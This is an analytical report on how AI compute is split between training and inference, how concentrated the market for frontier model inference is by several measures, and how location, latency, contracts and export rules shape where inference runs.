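Epoch AI has published a formal model of the split, based on how a developer can reach a given quality of answer with the least compute. The model does not include revenue.

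A developer can often get the same quality by training a smaller model on more data, which reduces the compute needed for each answer. Or it can use less compute for training and have the model reason at length, or make several attempts, on each request. Epoch AI's 2023 study of such techniques, by Villalobos and Atkinson, gives a rule of thumb that each one cuts either training or inference compute about tenfold while increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold.

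Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. Using ten times as much for training would let it serve users equally well with a tenth of the inference compute, reducing the total from 101 units to 20. Once each uses 10 units, trading more training for less inference, or the reverse, would raise the total.

In general, suppose that β factors of 10 of extra training save α factors of 10 of inference. A developer that spends T on training and I on inference can move to T × 10^(βt) and I × 10^(−αt), for any t, without changing quality. The total is lowest where a small change in t makes no difference, which happens when βT = αI. The cheapest split is therefore:

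training's share = α ÷ (α + β)

inference's share = β ÷ (α + β)

If using 10 times as much compute for training cuts the compute needed for inference by a factor of 100, α is 2 and β is 1, so training should get two-thirds of the compute. Epoch AI checks this with a budget of 300 units. Starting from 150 units each, raising training by 0.1 orders of magnitude and cutting inference by 0.2 lowers the total to about 283. Starting from 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same change raises the total to about 315.

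Putting Villalobos and Atkinson's ranges into the formula gives an inference share for each technique, assuming the exchange rate stays constant over the whole range.

| Technique | Range in training (factors of 10) | Range in inference (factors of 10) | Cheapest inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 63% |
| Removing parameters after training | about 1 | about 1 | 50% |
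| Searching ahead, in game-playing systems | 1.6 | 1.6 | 50% |
| Many attempts, expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 | 41% |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 33% |

Inference would take nine-tenths of total compute only if cutting inference compute tenfold required a billionfold increase in training compute. No technique in the table requires nearly that large an increase.

In the model, growth in use also leaves the split between training and inference unchanged once the developer adjusts. Suppose the developer using 10 units of compute for each gains ten times as many users. If it keeps the same AI model, inference rises to 100 units and the total to 110. It can lower that total by training a model that takes less compute to run. The total is lowest, at about 63 units, when training and inference each take about 32.

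Epoch AI's main doubt about the model is whether developers will run out of these trades. Once a developer has exhausted every way of saving on inference, more training can't offset the demand from new users, so inference would grow in step with use and could take up most of the compute. The model also assumes that developers know future demand. It leaves out the tighter memory limits on inference and the fall in compute prices over time, which favours spending later.

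A bigger problem here is that the model weighs compute for training an AI system against compute for running that same system, whereas most R&D compute goes to experiments and unreleased systems. OpenAI's inference share for 2024 was 81% or 29%, depending on how much of R&D counts as training. The model's even split falls between these figures and doesn't show which is the right comparison. The model also holds quality fixed, although developers competing for customers mostly want a better system rather than the same one at lower cost.

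### Forces on each side

Longer reasoning moves compute towards inference. Epoch AI lists step-by-step reasoning and repeated attempts among the techniques that achieve the same performance with less training compute and more inference compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 is probably an example. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), new reinforcement-learning methods gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a $200 million pre-training run shrinks to $20 million, with $2 million of later training in both cases. However, reasoning models use more compute on each request because they write long chains of text.

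Agents also push the split toward inference because they take on longer jobs. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens may be growing about tenfold a year while the number the world could serve grows only three- to fourfold, though it warns that the two are hard to compare. If those rates are right, meeting all the demand would require inference's share of compute to rise by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3 in a year. A developer that uses 30% of its compute for inference would have to use 75% to 100%. It could not repeat that increase the next year, so prices would have to rise or some customers would have to go without.

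When tokens take less compute, they get cheaper, and people may use so many more of them that total inference compute rises. With a chip that halves the compute per token, inference compute falls if token use less than doubles and rises if it more than doubles. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the second case, known as the Jevons paradox, with usage rising faster than costs fall. But rising spending alone doesn't prove that lower prices caused the increase. People also use more tokens because the models have improved, and better models take development compute to build.

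Developers' spending on experiments can rise even when the final training run shrinks. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, the year it released GPT-5. Reinforcement learning was also growing from a very small base. Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it. By one estimate, the later stages were growing tenfold every four months, which would bring them level with pre-training in eight months. After that, each tripling of the later stages nearly triples the cost of the whole run, so Epoch AI didn't expect that growth rate to last much more than a year.

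The companies in front may need the most experiments. Denain and Wu argue that a leader has to try many research directions, while followers can learn from its publications, train on its models' outputs, or benefit from knowing that something is possible. Final runs took a larger share of R&D compute at MiniMax than at OpenAI, which fits this account, but Z.ai doesn't fit it, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Patel says large final runs don't use a company's whole fleet because coordinating more chips on one job is hard. According to him, Anthropic used less than 200 megawatts for about two months to pre-train Mythos, when it had gigawatts available.

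Safety restrictions don't necessarily free compute for customers either. In August, OpenAI required stricter security for work on its Astra model. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers found other uses for the chips, and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Those percentages imply that Astra-class work had been only about a quarter of the total, so the total hardly changed.

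### Whether inference must take over

OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 fits the common claim that inference must come to dominate as AI spreads. Epoch AI's figures for 2024, taken from press reports, are $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. If OpenAI spread it over two years, the full research bill was $2 billion and inference took 26% of total compute spending. Inference's share would be 20% if the cost was spread over four years, and 31% if the full bill was only $1 billion. Epoch AI reads 2025 as a roughly even split, so inference's share rose under all three assumptions.

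Anthropic's paid serving moved in the opposite direction, from at most 44% of compute spending in the first half of 2025 to at most 27% a year later, while its revenue grew 14-fold. Rapid growth in use therefore doesn't guarantee that inference will take up most of a developer's compute. A developer with more demand than it can meet chooses how much to serve, and Anthropic could raise revenue per chip and put most of its new capacity into R&D. OpenAI had less freedom to do this because it had hundreds of millions of free users to keep.

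Patel thinks Anthropic's shift toward research continued over the summer of 2026. The company's monthly revenue gains had levelled off while its compute kept growing, so he infers that research was getting more of each new megawatt. This evidence is weak on its own, since revenue gains can also level off when a developer holds back its best models, which Patel says was happening. Anthropic's purchases of short-term compute in the third quarter may even have reversed the shift.

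Patel's view is consistent with one version of the common claim. He expects most compute to go to forward passes made during training. Forward passes are the calculation that defines inference, so inference could use most compute even as the share that goes to serving shrinks.

### Agents inside the laboratories

Agent use by AI developers' own staff grows without appearing in customer counts. Before June 2026, OpenAI's internal agents ran for fewer total hours than its research organisation's staff worked. By mid-August, according to OpenAI, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. That is about 25 hours, or on average one agent per researcher running around the clock. Running time may include waiting for experiments and tools, when the agent uses little or no compute.

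In August, the median researcher used a little over $600 of tokens a day at customer prices, but a tenth of the researchers used more than $7,000. The average must therefore have been above $940, since the top tenth alone adds $700 to it and the next four-tenths add another $240. For every thousand researchers, that is at least $340 million a year, or about 0.7% of the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI reports OpenAI has committed to compute in 2026. The share would be lower in practice because customer prices include OpenAI's margin.

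Epoch AI found that the value of researchers' agent use had recently been doubling roughly every month. Six more doublings would take the $340 million to $22 billion a year, or 44% of the 2026 budget. Unless the doubling slows within months, internal agents will become one of OpenAI's largest workloads. The company would presumably book the cost under R&D, so outsiders would see serving's share of compute fall while inference grew.

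Physical capacity is unlikely to slow the growth in AI developers' use of agents for their own research. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models. A developer with several thousand researchers would need a tiny part of that even if each ran a hundred agents. The tighter limits are probably how much its researchers can supervise and the other uses it has for its chips.

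### Two developers' share of the world's compute

The world's split also depends on how much compute the leading developers control. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In a deliberately naive illustration, it assumes that they start at 20% and that their compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's had, while the world's grows threefold. Their share would then grow by a third each year (4 ÷ 3 = 1.33) and reach 40% in 2.4 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.33), which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5. If nobody retires old chips, the same growth rates also give their share of the capacity added each year.

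| Years from the start | Share of all compute | Share of compute added that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | |
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

Patel's figures, which are based on signed contracts, are close to those in the last column. He puts the two developers' share of added capacity at about 30% in 2026 and 40–50% in 2027. But he measures capacity in gigawatts and says new chips do three to five times as much computing per watt as the previous generation, so the figures match less closely than they appear to.

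Small changes in the growth rates greatly change the timing. If the world's total grows only 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for quarterly additions, and the two developers keep growing fourfold, they reach 40% in a year and a half. If they slow to threefold growth, with the same world growth, they take 3.8 years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. This favours the faster cases, because a dollar buys more compute each year and so compute grows faster than spending. But both developers may be paying more for capacity they need quickly.

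The projection can't extend past its fifth year, when everybody else would get only 5% of the added compute. In the sixth, the two developers would have more than 100% of the world's total. Once they have no more share to gain, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI calculates that keeping to fourfold growth after that would mean more than doubling the industry's capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

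Rising prices could stop the concentration sooner. According to Patel, anybody can rent chips, run an open-weight model and earn more than the $10–15 million a year that a megawatt costs, so the two developers have to outbid all of these users. He thinks the price would rise to $25–50 million if the developers took 70% of new capacity, and he doubts that Google, Meta and Amazon would sell them that much. He calls a combined 100 gigawatts by the end of 2028 a very aggressive goal for the two developers. By his figures, they would reach it only if the world added 80 gigawatts that year, his upper bound, and they took about 80% of it.

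Finance is a less immediate limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced almost $50 billion of debt for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. But Broadcom, which profits from the chips, backs $30 billion of the $34.5 billion that lenders committed for computing equipment. Lenders charged 8.5% on the part Broadcom doesn't back, which is also repaid last, and 5.75% on most of the rest. This shows that investors will lend to a young company when a rich supplier shares the risk, but suppliers can take on only a limited amount of it. The hyperscalers' finances are also stretched. Epoch AI projected in June that their capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

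Regulation and the developers' own caution could also slow them. A developer that withholds its best model earns less per megawatt, so it is less able to outbid companies running open-weight models for new capacity. Patel thinks this is already happening, and that state limits on data centres would raise the price of compute for everyone.

If the concentration continues, it could lower inference's share of the world's compute even while use of AI grows. Suppose the two developers put 30% of their compute into serving and everybody else puts 60% into inference. Inference's share then falls from 54% when the developers have 20% of the world's compute to 46% when they have 47%, three years into Epoch AI's illustration. If the developers put half of their compute into serving instead, the share falls only from 58% to 55%.

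## Measuring how few companies sell frontier inference

The number of companies selling access to the most capable models depends on which models an analyst includes, and on whether the analyst counts developers, API providers or cloud hosts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude, and dozens of small companies sell free models developed by others. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic came to control half of the world's AI compute, a regulator could not infer the number of sellers from that share.

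### Choosing the market

The widest market is all AI, including recommender systems and image generation. It isn't very concentrated, since the five largest developers had between a third and a half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Counting only language models excludes recommenders, but still groups a cheap model that sorts emails with one that can write software for hours. The market that matters most for serious misuse is frontier inference, meaning inference on models at or near the most capable available.

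Which models count as frontier is a judgement, and a small change in the cutoff can greatly change the number of companies that sell frontier inference. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Sacra reports that US companies such as Fireworks now sell it. If Kimi K3 counts as a frontier model, any company with enough chips can sell frontier inference, but if the cutoff is just above it, only a handful can.

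Companies don't publish sales by model capability. Stronger models usually cost more, so analysts often use spending as a rough guide to frontier sales. Anthropic charges $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1, which it offers for customers' most demanding work. A market share measured in dollars therefore gives frontier models more weight than one measured in tokens.

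### Two measures of concentration

The concentration ratio adds up the shares of the largest k companies, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squares of every company's percentage share:

CRk = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

One company with the whole market gives an HHI of 10,000, and ten equal companies give 1,000. The HHI squares each company's share, so it picks up differences that the three-company ratio misses. Three companies with shares of 30%, 29% and 29% have the same three-company ratio as three with 80%, 4% and 4%, but the first group contributes about 2,600 to the HHI and the second about 6,400.

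Both measures depend on whether the analyst counts developers, API providers or hosts. Suppose customers send 100 requests to Claude, 50 through Anthropic, 30 through Amazon and 20 through Google. There is one developer, so the HHI for developers is 10,000. For API providers it is 50² + 30² + 20², or 3,800. If Anthropic runs half of its 50 requests on Amazon's machines and half on Google's, Amazon hosts 55 requests and Google 45, so the HHI for hosts is 5,050.

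The next table applies the formulas to real shares from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers reach many companies' models through one account. The shares are for text requests in the week beginning 19 October 2026. OpenRouter's table leaves the second name blank, but the company is almost certainly Google.

| Developer | Share of requests (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 26.5 | 702 |
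| Google | 20.1 | 404 |
| OpenAI | 18.5 | 342 |
| Z.ai | 10.7 | 114 |
| Anthropic | 5.5 | 30 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 4.7 | 22 |
| Mistral AI | 2.0 | 4 |
| MiniMax | 2.0 | 4 |
| Tencent | 1.8 | 3 |
| All others | 8.3 | 0–14 |
| Total | 100 | 1,627–1,641 |

The three largest developers have 65% of requests and the five largest have 81%. The HHI is about 1,630, roughly what six equal companies would produce. The developers grouped as "others" add little to it because none of them can be larger than Tencent. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so this one is just below the threshold.

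### How the answer changes with the measure

Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates how many tokens each API provider on the same router handled on 27 November and how much it billed. The two rankings differ greatly. DeepSeek's own service led with 16.7% of tokens but had only 3.9% of billings, while OpenAI had 4.9% of tokens and 26.4% of billings. Dividing billings by tokens gives about $4 per million tokens for OpenAI and $0.16 for DeepSeek.

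Vantage also lists some companies more than once. Amazon has two entries, Claude Platform on AWS (6.5% of billings) and Amazon Bedrock (5.9%), and Google has at least two. Combining each company's entries raises the HHI. Crediting all of Amazon's billings to Anthropic and all of Microsoft's to OpenAI raises it further.

| What the analyst counts on OpenRouter | Three largest | HHI |
|---|---|---|
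| Developers, by requests (October) | 65% | about 1,630 |
| API providers, by tokens (November) | 37% | 600–650 |
| API providers, by billings, each route separate | 58% | about 1,320 |
| API providers, by billings, routes combined | 62% | about 1,510 |
| Developers, by billings | 76% | about 2,030 |

The last row is approximate. It somewhat overstates Anthropic's share because Amazon sells other developers' models as well as Claude, but it also understates it because Google sells Claude too. Still, the same router can look like a market of many small sellers or a highly concentrated one.

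Companies' shares of a router's tokens can also change sharply within days. In the week to 27 November, Tencent's share fell by 34 percentage points, from what must have been about 47%. The HHI for tokens would therefore have been above 2,100 a week earlier, compared with about 600 afterwards. Free offers probably cause many of these swings. In one October week, use of a free MiniMax model rose more than tenfold.

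OpenRouter handles only a small part of what the leading developers sell. Vantage's estimates for Claude add up to $7.4 million a day across its three routes, or $2.7 billion a year, while Sacra put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $80 billion at the end of October. So OpenRouter carried about 3% of Anthropic's business. OpenRouter's users have chosen a service that makes switching models easy, and they probably care more about price than a bank or law firm with a direct contract does. Small, cheap and new models are likely to look more important there than elsewhere.

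OpenRouter's history shows how much such users will switch between developers. According to Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026), Chinese developers' share of tokens rose from 15% to 52% in the year to April 2026, while Google's fell from about 37% to 13% and Anthropic's from about 25% to 12%. Google and Anthropic each handled several times as many tokens as before, but total traffic grew faster. OpenRouter is still a small business, with an estimated $140 million of annualised revenue in July, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*.

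### Revenue and surveys

Developers' revenue covers far more of the market, but OpenAI and Anthropic count it differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the cloud's fee as a marketing cost. OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models, as Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains. It has received no share since April 2026.

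If each developer's models brought in $10 billion directly and $10 billion through clouds, Anthropic would report $20 billion, while OpenAI would report $12 billion under the old terms or $10 billion under the new ones. Anthropic would then appear to have 63% or 67% of a market that the two share equally. OpenAI has complained to investors that Anthropic's method inflates revenue by billions of dollars. According to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), Anthropic says it follows established practice because it sets the prices and delivers the service.

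Revenue can't give a three-company ratio either, because Google's sales of Gemini are spread across the results of its cloud and consumer businesses. Surveys of business customers include Google, but investors in AI companies run the best-known ones. In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures (2025) gave Anthropic 32% of enterprise use of language models, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. Menlo's year-end figures were 40%, 27% and 21%, with Meta at 8%, according to Aigazine. The year-end shares give a three-company ratio of 88% and an HHI of about 2,840.

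Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, and Gülen (2025) notes that the summer survey covered only 150 technical decision-makers. Menlo's shares measure how much companies use each developer's models in working products, not how much they spend. When the venture capital firm a16z asked about spending, OpenAI led instead, at about 56%. It also found that 44% of companies were using Anthropic's models in production. In a panel of about 1,000 companies that a16z cites, around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. These two figures total more than 100% because many companies use both, so they can't be used in a concentration ratio or an HHI.

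The investors disagree about who leads, but that matters less to a regulator than the leaders' combined share. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together have 88% in Menlo's survey and about 76% of estimated billings on OpenRouter. The survey probably overstates their share because it asks established companies, and OpenRouter probably understates it because its users like cheap models. A reasonable estimate is that the three take between three-quarters and nine-tenths of spending on language models sold outside China. If frontier inference excludes open-weight models, almost all spending goes to the same three, with smaller amounts going to SpaceXAI and Meta.

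The evidence on cloud hosts is weaker. General cloud market shares include storage, databases and ordinary websites, and exclude chips that a company keeps for its own models. Ownership of AI chips is a better guide. The five biggest owners had 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but one of them, Meta, sells little capacity to others.

### How Claude and OpenAI's models reach customers

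Cloud companies brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 32% in 2024. In 2025, $2.16 billion, or 47% of revenue, came through Amazon and Google, according to Reuters. With Microsoft included, the share was 48% in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

Epoch AI had estimated only 20–25% for 2025. It started from reports that Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million, close to the $351 million that Reuters calculated from the filing, but it overestimated the clouds' fee. The clouds reportedly receive about half of Anthropic's gross margin on these sales. Epoch AI assumed a margin of 40–80%, so it expected them to keep 20 to 40 cents per dollar, but they kept about 16. Anthropic's margin was only about 12% in the first half of 2025, so half of the year's average margin could well have been as low as 16%.

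The fee rose along with the margin. Payments to channel partners, which include the clouds, were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. If nearly all of that went to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar. An estimate of the clouds' sales based on the fees and the 2025 rate would be too high by a factor of two.

The higher sales figure could also double Epoch AI's estimate that cloud sales of Claude used about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, but only if the clouds delivered Claude through their own services and these sales used as much compute per dollar as Anthropic's direct sales. Anthropic may have delivered some of the service itself, since customers can pay for its services through a cloud account.

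Claude was the only frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds in spring 2026, according to Asianet Newsable. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure, and Amazon has also sold them since 2026. The service a customer uses determines which companies can see the request. A model has to work on readable text, so whoever runs the service that accepts a request can read it, at least in principle.

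| Route | Who runs the machines | Who receives the text of the request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, bought from Anthropic | Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI and other suppliers | Anthropic |
| Claude, through a cloud's own service | Usually that cloud | The cloud, and Anthropic if the cloud passes it on |
| OpenAI's models, bought from OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's models, through Azure or Amazon | Microsoft or Amazon | The cloud, and OpenAI if the cloud passes it on |
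| Open-weight model, through an API provider | The provider or its landlord | The provider |

In the first and third rows, the company that owns the machines controls the hardware but would normally learn little more than how much of it the developer uses. In the second and fourth rows, the developer may know how much a customer bought without seeing what the customer asked. Anthropic's warning in its filing that cloud providers have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" is about business information, not the text customers send.

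Customers can change routes without changing models. On OpenRouter in late August, Amazon's two routes took 71% of the estimated billings for Claude, assuming all of Bedrock's billings were for Claude. Three months later they took 42%. A rule that applied only to Anthropic's own service would have covered less than a third of this spending in August and more than half in November.

Anthropic alone develops Claude, but several companies host it. Anthropic has promised at least $110 billion to Amazon, slightly more to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, and has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI. A regulator that relied on hosts to monitor Claude would have to include all four and the owners of the equipment that Anthropic leases.

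### Anthropic's customers

Concentration among buyers also affects oversight, because a developer can check a few large accounts more closely than millions of small ones. Anthropic is becoming less dependent on its largest customers. Two unnamed customers each produced 12% of its revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 no customer produced more than 10%, and the five largest together produced about 25%, according to Sacra. The five largest produced 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half, assuming they were the same five companies.

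About 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September and accounted for 74% of revenue. The other 40 million or so provided 26%. A company of Anthropic's size could check the identity and purpose of 11,900 organisations, but a person planning harm might spend a few hundred dollars and would be among the 40 million.

Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5–7% of its revenue over those nine months, or $1.7–2.3 billion. The figure covers commercial breaches as well as harmful use, so it is weak evidence of how many customers were dangerous. Anthropic can therefore recognise a good deal of rule-breaking, but it had already collected the money by the time it did.

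### The many sellers of open-weight models

API providers can sell access to an open-weight model without asking the developer. Vantage listed 103 API providers on OpenRouter on 26 August 2026 and observed traffic at 82 of them. Developers' own services and the large clouds took most of the money. Thirty-eight of the 82 billed less than $10,000 a day, including nine that billed nothing.

Small providers can grow quickly. Wafer went from 29 billion tokens a day in August to 1.88 trillion in November, about a 65-fold increase, and became the fourth-largest provider by tokens. Vantage observed no traffic for InferenceNet in August, but InferenceNet ranked ninth in November. Other providers nearly disappeared, such as AtlasCloud, whose traffic fell by almost 100% in the last week of November. A regulator who listed providers in August would have missed or barely noticed four of November's ten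 largest.

Selling another developer's model can also leave fewer records of how customers used it. Fireworks offers Kimi K3 on servers in the United States with "zero data retention", meaning it does not keep customers' requests. It could still screen requests as they arrive and refuse to answer them. But if investigators asked about a named customer a month later, Fireworks would have no conversations to show them, and Moonshot AI, the model's developer, would never have received any.

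Competition makes screening less effective. If one of thirty companies hosting a model refuses a request, the customer can send it to the other twenty-nine. A refusal by the developer of a closed model is harder to get around, because the customer must find another route to that model or use a different one.

### China as a separate market

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so users there choose among Chinese companies' models. If CAICT's total is right, ByteDance has 36% of the country's tokens, which alone would contribute about 1,300 points to the HHI.

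Combining the two markets gives a misleading average. Suppose three US developers have 88% of the market outside China and none inside it, and China accounts for a quarter of the world's spending. Their share of the world market would be 66%. A US regulator relying on that figure would underestimate its own reach at home and overestimate it in China, where it is close to zero.

The division should follow where the service operates, not where the model comes from. Models from Chinese developers receive at least 46% of requests on OpenRouter, and removing those developers from the October table would raise the HHI from about 1,630 to about 2,650. But many of those requests go to companies outside China that run Chinese open-weight models on their own hardware and answer to their own governments. Excluding those requests would make inference outside China look far more concentrated than it is.

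### Resellers, free use and internal use

An application company that buys access to Claude and sells a legal assistant is a reseller of inference. Counting it as another seller makes the market look less concentrated than it is, because every request still goes through Anthropic or a cloud provider. This affects a large part of the market, since more than half of businesses' AI spending in 2025 went to applications, according to a second Menlo Ventures report (2025). Resellers also hide individual users, because Anthropic may see one large account where there are thousands of people.

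Resale can lead to double counting too. A request to Claude that goes through OpenRouter and Amazon might appear in the token totals of OpenRouter, Amazon and Anthropic. Some application companies stop buying inference and run their own models. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. A survey that asked programmers whose model they used might record Cursor, Moonshot AI or neither.

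Revenue shares are also distorted because they leave out free use. Most of ChatGPT's billion weekly users pay nothing, and Google gives away AI summaries with its searches. Suppose three developers have 80% of paid tokens. If free use adds half as many tokens again, and the same three have 95% of those, their share of all tokens is 85%. On a router, free offers can have the opposite effect. Vantage's August figures include about 5 trillion tokens a day, 28% of the total, for which the providers billed nothing. Four trillion of those went to a provider listed only as "Stealth".

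None of these figures includes developers' internal use, where inference is most concentrated. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 but different safeguards, only through restricted programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. When a developer has not released a model at all, only its own staff and agents use it.

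## Finding where inference runs

A few companies may sell most frontier inference, but a government has the most power over machines on its own territory, so the location of those machines matters. For most requests, users can't tell how far away the machine is, so providers don't have to place machines near them and can choose locations for other reasons.

### What distance adds to a reply

The time a user waits for a complete reply has three parts:

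response time = network delay + time to first token + generation time

Network delay is the time the request and the start of the reply spend travelling. Time to first token covers any wait for a free chip and the time spent reading the input. Generation time is the length of the answer divided by the speed at which the service writes it.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so each extra 1,000 km adds 10 milliseconds to a round trip. A 700-token answer takes 9 seconds to write at 78 tokens a second, the average that CAICT found for Chinese services. If the first token takes 1 second to arrive, the user waits 10 seconds in total. Putting the machine 6,000 km away, roughly the distance from Paris to New York, adds 60 milliseconds, or 0.6%. Distance delays only the start of the answer, because the tokens then arrive as fast as the chip writes them.

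Real connections are slower because cables take detours and a new encrypted connection usually needs two round trips before the request can be sent. If the cable is 1.5 times as long as the straight line, three round trips take 270 milliseconds, which is still less than 3% of the wait. The choice of platform can nearly double the writing speed, so it matters far more to this user than whether the server is across an ocean.

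Voice is different because a half-second pause already feels slow. Suppose a voice assistant has to start speaking within 500 milliseconds, and needs 150 to detect that the person has finished, 200 to produce the first token and 100 to turn the first words into sound. That leaves 50 for the network, enough for a round trip to machines 5,000 km away in a straight line, or about 3,300 km away with the same detours. The provider therefore needs machines on the user's continent, but they don't have to be in the user's city.

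Robots can have much tighter limits. A robot that corrects its movements 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each correction. If the model takes 10 of those milliseconds, the computer running it can be at most 1,000 km away, and realistically a few hundred. A dropped connection could also be dangerous, so it makes sense to handle the fast corrections on the robot and use a distant model only for slower decisions, such as which object to pick up next.

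Agents run into the same problem when they take many short steps. If the model is 6,000 km from the files and programs the agent works with, each step takes an extra 60 milliseconds. That hardly matters when a step takes 5 seconds. But an agent that makes 1,000 calls of 0.2 seconds each needs 200 seconds for inference and another 60 for the network, so the network takes up 23% of the total time. The remedy is to run the agent's tools next to the model, so that only the instructions and the result have to travel the 6,000 km.

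*The geography of AI compute*, a paper from the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), lists low delay as one reason for countries to care where compute is located. Based on the arithmetic, this reason seems to apply to real-time uses but to very little of the chat, coding and document work that makes up much of today's demand.

### Power, chips, contracts and law

Data centres need electricity, cooling and good network connections. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that regions short of these face barriers to running AI systems, whatever software they have. Epoch AI finds that the record for power use at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Inference is easier to spread out than a large training run, because each reply needs only a small group of chips and the groups don't have to work together. A provider can therefore serve customers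 from many medium-sized sites, or from whatever part of a giant campus its researchers aren't using.

Requests move across time zones to where there is spare capacity. When offices in Frankfurt are busy at two in the afternoon, it is five in the morning in Oregon. Start-ups in Kenya instead work at night to rent overseas chips more cheaply, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*.

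Contracts can tie inference to a place. A developer that has rented a campus in Indiana pays for it no matter where its customers live, so it has a reason to send their requests there. Customers can also reserve capacity, but on Amazon's Bedrock service they can't do so with the profiles that spread requests over several regions, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud division.

Data residency, a legal or contractual requirement to store or process data in a particular territory, works in the other direction. The EU's data-protection law does not require companies to keep personal data in Europe, but it restricts transfers abroad, and many companies find it simpler to keep the data at home. The planned Cloud and AI Development Act goes further, with four tiers of sovereignty that set stricter demands for European ownership and location for more sensitive work, as Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty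 Are You Buying* explains. For work that is not sensitive, the act mostly requires the data to stay in the EU, so American companies could comply by using their European sites.

US export controls affect where inference runs because they limit who can obtain chips. In January 2026 the US Department of Commerce eased its policy on selling chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 to China, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters had to identify any remote users in countries of concern, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

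ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that a rule issued on 16 November requires suppliers to get a licence before sending chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies remote access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain licences. The rule also requires a licence to ship any advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments monthly.

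ChinaTalk estimates that about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute that can train its most advanced models, is in rented data centres abroad. If the US enforces the rule, which ChinaTalk doubts, some Chinese inference would have to move back to China. Some could also move to the United States, where the rule does not yet cover data centres. The threshold still allows a good deal of inference. On the middle assumptions used earlier for Google, 760 H100s could process about 200 billion tokens a day, roughly 1% of the API traffic that OpenAI reported in March.

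### How a request moves between regions

Cloud companies group their data centres into regions, each a cluster of connected sites in one area. On Bedrock, a customer sends a request to a source region. The request specifies an inference profile, a list of regions that may process it. Bedrock automatically picks one of these destination regions, "optimizing for performance", according to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*.

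A geographic profile keeps processing within an area such as the US, the EU or Asia-Pacific. AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* recommends it to organisations with data residency requirements. A global profile can use any of AWS's commercial regions. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) presents global routing as a way to absorb sudden bursts of traffic. AWS never changes the list of destinations in a geographic profile after creating it, but it adds new regions to global profiles as they open. A customer on a global profile may therefore have its requests processed in a new country without changing anything.

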